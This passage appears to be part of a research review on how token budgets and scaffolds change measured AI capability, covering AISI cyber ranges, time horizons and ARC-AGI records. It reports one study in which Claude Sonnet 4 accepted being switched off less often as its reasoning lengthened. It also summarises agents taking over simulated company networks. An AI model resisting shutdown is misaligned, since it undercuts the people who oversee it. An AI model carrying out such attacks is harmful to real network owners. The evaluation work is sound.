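Under this scoring rule, a capability curve can never fall, because a run that reaches a correct answer keeps its credit whatever the model does next. This is reasonable for a user who can check each answer and stop at a correct one. But a user who can't check answers would probably take the model's final one, and the rule still gives credit when the model has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

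McFadyen and colleagues tested this by rescoring the no-feedback runs using only the first or the last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept correct answers once they found them, so the last submission scored as well as the best one. The first submission must have scored lower, since later ones added 12.7 points in the no-feedback runs. The paper's findings on longer runs and parallel runs held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

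This check supports the shape of the curves more than their height. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound, which is fair for users who can recognise a correct answer. For other users, the generous scoring overstates performance, and on HealthBench this could outweigh how much the simple scaffold understates it.

### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues could also use the same runs to estimate what happens when a user splits a fixed budget across ten shorter runs. On TerminalBench, for example, they compared one run of up to 10 million tokens with ten runs of up to 1 million each. The ten runs count as a success if any of them solves the task.

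| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the three benchmarks where the model uses tools, a single run did better than ten fresh starts until the total budget was close to the cap. These tasks take many steps, and a short run may stop before it makes useful progress. HealthBench and HLE don't need many steps before the model makes useful progress, so ten fresh starts helped even at small budgets.

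The large gains on HealthBench and HLE assume that someone can tell which of the ten runs was right, but these are the two benchmarks where a user is least likely to have a checker. The ten runs also probably used more tokens than the single run, although both had the same total allowance. Nearly all HLE runs without feedback stopped because of repetition, so a single run often left much of its 5 million tokens unused.

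Grading errors may also have inflated the HealthBench gain. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24, where a full score is 1, and were about as often too high as too low. They argue that such errors cancel out on average, but errors don't cancel when only the best score matters, and the HealthBench comparison counts a success if any of the ten runs scores above the pass mark of 0.38. Suppose an answer deserves 0.2 and the errors follow a normal distribution. A single grading would pass it about 23% of the time. With ten such answers and independent errors, at least one would pass about 92% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since the errors tended to cluster on the same questions. This is a minor concern on HLE, where the grader accepted only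 one of 2,186 wrong answers.

The tendency of newer models to gain less from splitting was strongest on TerminalBench, where Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one, and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but the trend is what we would expect if newer models are better at noticing and recovering from their mistakes, which would make a fresh start less valuable.

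### What newer models do with the same budget

A higher score at a large budget can mean that a model solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

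The following estimates compare the oldest model with the newest on tasks of average difficulty. Reach rose by about 63 points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on HLE, 10 on HealthBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose by about 60 points on FrontierMath, 22 on HLE, 15 on TerminalBench and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed roughly half as many output tokens on HealthBench, a third fewer on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or HLE.

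Newer models may look less efficient than they are because they solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens. Among tasks that every model could solve, the savings remained on the three benchmarks that had shown them. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for the comparison.

These results compare models with different training, so they don't measure the effect of compute alone. But they help explain why a budget that was large enough for an old model may be too small for a new one. To find out whether a new model can solve longer and harder tasks, a tester has to allow enough tokens for them.

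The evidence from these five benchmarks is mixed on AISI's further claim that newer models gain more from additional compute. Newer models tended to have steeper curves on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.60 (1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one). The correlation was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. AISI also reports, in work not yet published, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

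### Changing the scaffold as well

The main limitation of the AISI experiment is that it used only one scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) varied the scaffold and kept the models and questions the same. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, and its questions may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each.

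One scaffold was the ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that carries out the steps and a rater that reviews progress, with the same model playing all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in response to a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

That 28-point gap is probably near the upper end of the plausible range for the real effect. It excludes runs that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. Most of these failures occurred with the two structured scaffolds, so excluding them may also have removed harder questions from one side of the comparison. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool. The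 two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's estimated gain over using ReAct was nearly the same with each, so better tools could account for much of the gap.

The improvement did not come from more compute. Averaged over the five models on the harder questions, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the plan written in advance. ReAct also produced the most output, about 4,800 tokens compared with roughly 3,000 for each of the others, although Opus wrote slightly more with the plan written in advance than with ReAct. A user can therefore get better results from the same weights while using less compute, and a test that only raises a ReAct agent's token budget will not show this improvement.

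Structured scaffolds did not help every model. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it had to plan in advance, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 to 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus depended on the scaffold more than any other Anthropic model, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend on it less. These results come from one independent researcher who ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, so they may not carry over to models that reason at length before acting.

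### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions, say, an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%. In the reasoning transcripts, the model considers the simple answer and then returns to the irrelevant details.

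For those results, the researchers set the reasoning budget. They also ran tests with no set budget, collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. DeepSeek's R1 model showed the steepest decline in these tests. When a question contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But this doesn't show that the length caused the errors, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the budget, R1 showed no such decline on this task.

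The effect also varied with the model and the information available. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with longer reasoning when the distractions were about probability, and rose when they were code. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

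Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including the GSM8K set that Verma used. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes needless reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked such changes of answer and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. A single budget for a whole benchmark can therefore be too large for some problems and too small for others.

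More reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions about its own behaviour. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it would feel about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as the reasoning budget rose. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Sonnet 4's answers often included doubts about whether its stated preferences were real, so they are weak evidence of what it would do. The results better support the conclusion that safety test results at one reasoning budget may not hold at another.

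These experiments used at most about 16,000 tokens of reasoning and gave the models no tools, while AISI's agents could use millions of tokens and often test their own work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) is a closer comparison for agents. It found that the performance of ten leading models plateaued as runs got longer, and that parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models could not reliably choose the right result. But the study excluded methods that compress the transcript as it grows. AISI's scaffold used such a method to keep long runs going, so the same models could plateau at different run lengths in the two experiments.

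## Cyber tests and time horizons measured at different budgets

The experiments described so far mostly tested general skills such as mathematics and programming. AISI has also published scores at different budgets for attacking computer systems, a skill that could do serious harm. It published one set of results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, working with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the transcript as it grew.

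### Tasks that models solve only late in a run

Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Similar gains therefore required more tokens as the budget grew. Going from 5 million to 10 million takes 5 million extra tokens per run, while going from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million extra.

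Success on a single task doesn't rise this smoothly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied two agent evaluations and found that the chance of solving a given task follows an S-shaped curve, rising over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average over many tasks looks smooth because this rise happens at different budgets for different tasks. Repeated short attempts give a more gradual curve. By the formula for pass@k, raising the chance of success on a hard task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. A longer run can achieve the same gain with a smaller increase in tokens, so a tester whose budget is just below the range where success rises may see almost no successes on a task that the model would usually solve with a few times the budget.

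The cost of a single run was low enough that it is no reason to keep token budgets small. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 per run on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and almost $100 on some of the hardest. At $10 a run, the 58,000 failures needed to rule out success by a persistent user would cost $580,000 per task, compared with the $29 million calculated earlier at $500 a run. That is still too much for a whole set of tasks.

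Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker would get the most successes for their money at the budget where cost per success is lowest. That budget is less useful for measuring the most a model can do, because the success rate may keep rising after the cost per success starts to rise.

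### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A real attack requires many skills in sequence, but a single task tests only one, so AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to do this, and it later raised the estimate to 20.

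The following averages come from that paper and from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

| Model | Released or announced | Token budget | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 |

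At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, 18 months of new models added about eight steps to the number completed. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, added about six steps for Opus 4.6. This is probably the gain of "up to 59%" that AISI reports, which would make that figure a relative increase, equal to about 19 percentage points of the whole attack. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens added another six steps. On this range, a user who increased the budget tenfold gained about as much as one who waited two months for a much stronger model.

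The steps differ in difficulty, which makes these gains hard to compare. The best run in the original paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of human work. Some of the curves also average fewer runs at higher token budgets. AISI's April chart averages ten runs for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but only five runs continued past 10 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and three other models, so some of the apparent gain for those four may come from which runs continued.

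No model completed the range with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in six. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between three and six successes about a third of the time. The newer checkpoint's completion of the second range is better evidence that it is stronger.

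Some models stop making progress long before they run out of tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two open-weight models. One of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Token counts are also a poor measure of cost across models. In the same test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than the other two.

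### Why a cap shortens the time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, testers fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, then find the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen level, such as 80%. In its main series, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

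A cap of this kind affects long tasks first. AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work. Longer tasks needed more tokens. If every hour of human work took an agent one million tokens, a cap of 2.5 million would make every task over two and a half hours impossible, however skilled the agent, while a cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to 50 hours. Real tasks of similar length vary widely in the tokens they need, so the success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at one length. The fitted curve still falls too early, which makes the estimated time horizon too short.

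At the current frontier, AISI estimates that the 80% cyber horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget. If the trend were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months, but this is only a rough comparison because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

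The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the 2-hour one. In May the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. AISI said then that it could not calculate horizons without the small cap, because without it the models succeeded at nearly everything. Its July estimates use a statistical method that works even when almost every attempt succeeds. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. It is safer to conclude that the horizon at 50 million tokens is several times longer than at 2.5 million.

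The May results also show that the number of tokens a task needs can vary between models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. At AISI's rough rate of millions of tokens per hour of human work, eight-hour tasks should have needed far more. A strong model can evidently solve a task with fewer tokens, so a cap that distorts one model's score may hardly affect another's.

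Many evaluators try to avoid the problem by raising the budget until the score stops improving. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that the score at this plateau is not well defined if the curve never flattens. METR also expects agents' returns on extra spending to fall faster than humans' on most tasks today, so many tasks may have a plateau. However, AISI did not find one on The Last Ones for the strongest models it tested, with budgets up to 100 million tokens.

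Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, provided an independent check by applying METR's method to cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the findings, reports that the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. If they reran only the failures, this increase overstates the effect of the budget, because each failed task also got a second attempt. For example, a task with a 50% chance of success at either budget would have a 75% chance of success over two attempts.

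### Larger tasks or heavier spending

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt gives two reasons why a model may use more compute than its predecessor. It may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a human, or its compute may cost more relative to a human doing the same task. He uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from the second. When a model uses far more tokens than its predecessor, people often conclude that its progress depends on heavy spending and will stop when the spending becomes unaffordable, which Greenblatt argues confuses the two causes.

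Suppose a human charges $100 for a one-hour task and an agent does it for $5. If a new model does a ten-hour task for $50, it costs ten times as much but still 5% of the human's $1,000. A similar improvement next year could also keep the cost at 5%. If the new model instead needs $500 for the ten-hour task, its cost has risen to 50% of the human's, which leaves little room for another such increase before the human is cheaper.

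Greenblatt expects a given model's costs to rise at first roughly in proportion to the length of the task, as a human's do. Beyond some length, he expects returns to level off, so that each further gain takes much more compute. Better models extend the proportional range to longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though he thinks winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, probably did rely on much heavier spending per problem. His graphs use invented numbers, so they illustrate the difference between these two kinds of progress but are not evidence for it.

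The argument partly answers Ord, who had drawn attention to METR's cost curves, where the human line keeps rising in proportion to cost while every agent's horizon eventually stalls. In a reply to Greenblatt in February 2026, Ord said that the early part of the curves looked even better than Greenblatt thought. By his rough reading, some models' horizons grew as the fifth power of compute, so doubling the compute multiplied the horizon by 32. The slopes are probably this steep partly because METR counts a run as failed at every budget below the one at which the agent finished. An agent that uses most of its budget before submitting will therefore seem to gain the ability suddenly, even if it could have finished sooner when told to.

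AISI's comparison of tokens with human time is a better test. AISI found a power law relating the two, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, which is Greenblatt's case of larger tasks needing more compute. AISI doesn't specify which quantity the exponent applies to. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, the longer task needs only five times the tokens. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, it needs about 27 times the tokens, and the agent's cost per human hour nearly triples. AISI's examples fit the second, less favourable reading better, because they give thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long task, which is only 60 times as long.

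On either reading, much of the growth in token use comes from the size of the tasks, which supports Greenblatt. But the data can't show where returns level off for a given model. They cover only successful runs, and a model whose returns have levelled off mostly fails. They also combine many models and take the success that used the fewest tokens for each task. The hardest tasks have few successes to choose from, so that minimum tends to be higher, which makes token needs appear to rise faster than they do.

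The change in the frontier horizon provides a second, rougher check. The horizon grew about sevenfold when the budget grew 20-fold. It would have grown 20-fold if it were proportional to the budget, and less than threefold under Greenblatt's example of poor but useful returns, in which each doubling of the horizon takes eight times the compute. The true returns may be better than this suggests, because many agents finish without using all of a larger budget.

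Greenblatt's distinction affects who will pay for a released model's extra capability. Many users have a reason to buy more inference while it costs a small share of what a human would charge. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 costs $85, whereas 20 hours of expert work at $150 an hour costs $3,000. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so this compares an incomplete job with a complete one. Still, users could spend about 35 times as much before the agent cost as much as the expert.

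Spending on inference doesn't always buy as much progress as the same money spent on human work. The Decoder describes a METR comparison, also the source of the $150 hourly rate, based on a public project to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that each further one-percent gain costs about $2,500 in human labour, though it calls this figure very uncertain. It let six models work on an already highly optimised version with up to $10,000 of spending, enough to pay for about four such gains from humans, but the agents made only small contributions.

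### Whether commercial scaffolds add much

A test with a higher token budget may still understate a model's capability if the tester's scaffold is worse than the product users have. In February 2026, METR compared the simpler scaffolds it uses to measure time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and have tuned for their own models. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the simple loop that AISI also used. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out only the best.

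Neither product was clearly better. METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the results and repeating the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials with other models had not found major improvements either.

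METR checked whether too small a budget had limited the products' performance. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR measured it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. AISI found large gains on cyber tasks, but it started from a much lower cap of 2.5 million tokens and used different tasks and mostly different models, so the two results don't conflict. However, the increase from 2 to 14 hours can't be assumed to hold for software work in general.

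The comparison has some weaknesses. Users of these products usually check the agent's work and answer its questions, but METR left the agents to work alone. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also thinks that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could have moderately improved the products' performance. It tested GPT-5 in Codex, and a version of the model trained for Codex might have done better, though METR doubts that this would have more than doubled the time horizon.

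Starace found much larger differences between scaffolds on general research questions, but METR's result is the better guide to long software tasks. It suggests that a tester with a competent simple scaffold loses little by not using the standard commercial ones. It doesn't rule out a large gain from a scaffold built for one purpose, such as finding security flaws.

### Results from late 2026

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

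The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At least half of its runs therefore needed more than 50 million tokens, AISI's cap in its March tests. Under that cap, a model that succeeded every time would have appeared to fail at least half the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model cost less because its weights are different, not because the budget changed.

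The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. But the test was easier than AISI intended. A setup error gave the models too much access to the network's internal systems at the start, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The results are a lower bound for this simulation, but they could overstate success against a correctly configured network.

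*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026), which tested a wider range of budgets, gives reason to doubt that steady gains continue indefinitely. It measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated the quality of their solutions on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Independent sampling is a convenient baseline on this scale because it gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, provided that someone can pick out the best attempt. This is because, if one person makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, the best of the eleven solutions is ten times as likely to be among the ten.

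The agents kept improving as their budgets grew, and at some budgets they gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase. By the largest budgets, every system had fallen below that rate in the combined results. At that point, a user with a reliable way to choose among attempts could gain more from starting fresh ones than from letting an agent continue its run. The Last Ones used different tasks and a different measure, so the steady rise there is compatible with these results, but a straight-line rise on one cyber range is weak evidence that returns will hold elsewhere.

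### What simulated networks cannot show

Most of AISI's range results come from small, weakly defended networks, where an agent begins with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI notes that The Last Ones lacks active defenders and defensive tools, and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responds to incidents.

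The lack of a defender matters especially for the effect of compute, because an agent can then repeat a failed step for as long as someone pays for tokens. Suppose each try at a step has a 1% chance of success, and each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. Even with an unlimited budget, the chance of success is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Without the defender, the chance approaches 100% as the budget grows. A capability curve that keeps rising on an undefended range could therefore flatten early on a defended one.

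*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how well Opus 4.6 could defend simulated networks. In a military intelligence network, the attacker compromised none of the 15 computers. In a business network, the defender reduced the number of compromised computers by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. The paper doesn't vary the attacker's budget, so it doesn't show whether more compute would overcome the defence. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders.

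Real software is also harder because nobody has planted a flaw for the agent to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did better on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token. It also found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software. However, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

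## Records set by spending more on the same model

Evaluators such as AISI choose a scaffold and a budget in advance and report the score whether it is high or low. Someone trying to set a record can keep changing the budget, the scaffold and even the mix of models until a combination works. Some of the best-documented records are on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize runs entries itself on an unpublished set of puzzles, which it calls the semi-private set, so it is hard to tune a system to those answers.

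### GPT-4o and 2,048 programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set an early record with GPT-4o in June 2024, about a month after OpenAI first released the model. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists GPT-4o's ordinary score on the semi-private set as 5% and Greenblatt's score with the same model as 43%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), his system had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and ran each one on the example pairs to check whether it produced the right grids. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled.

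ARC Prize's rules limited the cost of an entry to $10,000, which is an average of at most $25 for each of the 400 public puzzles.

Not all of the 38-point gain came from extra attempts. ARC Prize measured the ordinary score with a minimal prompt, whereas Greenblatt asked for Python programs and had the model refine them. The system scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the unpublished ones, so the gain did not come from tuning to the public set. The program that won a 2020 competition on the same benchmark fell from 39% to 17% between the two sets.

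ARC Prize was unimpressed by the method. It pointed out that a brute-force search with no AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI, and that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. A high score at a large budget does partly measure the search. However, GPT-4o needed only about 2,000 programs to reach 43%, so the model must have narrowed the search greatly.

### Outsiders' systems on ARC-AGI-2

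ARC Prize designed the second version, ARC-AGI-2, to be harder to solve by brute force. The benchmark allows two guesses per answer. The table compares released models with two systems that outsiders built on them, all on the semi-private set.

| System | Models | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Google's high-budget mode | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
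| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Ordinary use, highest effort | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| OpenAI's high-budget mode | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Johan Land | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq, an AI company, announced preliminary results on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq gained 23 points over ordinary use of the model for about 38 times the cost. It also beat Google's high-budget mode by nine points for 40% of the price, so a developer's most expensive setting doesn't necessarily get the best results from its model.

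ARC Prize (2025) classes Poetiq's system as a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, and uses the feedback to produce a better one. Poetiq reported that the same loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 per task. It later claimed 75% with GPT-5.2, without adjusting the system to that model, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Poetiq measured the 75% itself on the public puzzles, so it is weaker evidence than the verified 54%.

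Johan Land, an independent researcher, submitted his system on 15 December 2025, four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and ARC Prize announced the result in February. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Opus 4.5. Some runs receive the grids as text, some receive them as a picture, and others write code. If the early candidates agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three more runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges, and each reads the reasoning behind every candidate and picks two answers.

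Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 in ordinary use, at about 20 times the cost. With 120 tasks in the set, chance alone would shift a score by about four points, so it can't explain a gain this large. The cost is less certain, because Land thinks failed and repeated calls to OpenAI's servers inflated it in the official run. His own run on the public set scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task, and even then only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded.

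Land's figures suggest that the candidates matter more than the judges, which he presents as the central idea. The public puzzles contain 167 grids to solve. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them (86%), and the whole system solved 128 (77%). The judges recovered seven grids that a majority vote would have missed, and solved one more by combining parts of several wrong answers, so a majority vote would have solved 120 (72%). If GPT-5.2 does about as well alone on the public set as on the semi-private one, most of the gain came from generating many varied candidates. Each full run costs about $2,400, and Land did not repeat it with parts removed, so he can't say how much of the gain came from using three models or from varying the format.

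Both results came within days of a model's release because the outsiders built on existing work. Land had developed his approach over several months on earlier models and switched to the new ones in December. Testers can't count on a long delay between a model's release and the first good scaffold for it, because the scaffold may already exist.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the goal is and how the game works. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number humans need. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model's release in *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for the model, one for each of two harnesses (its word for scaffolds). The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the cost of running the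 whole semi-private set, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
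| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The main difference is what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

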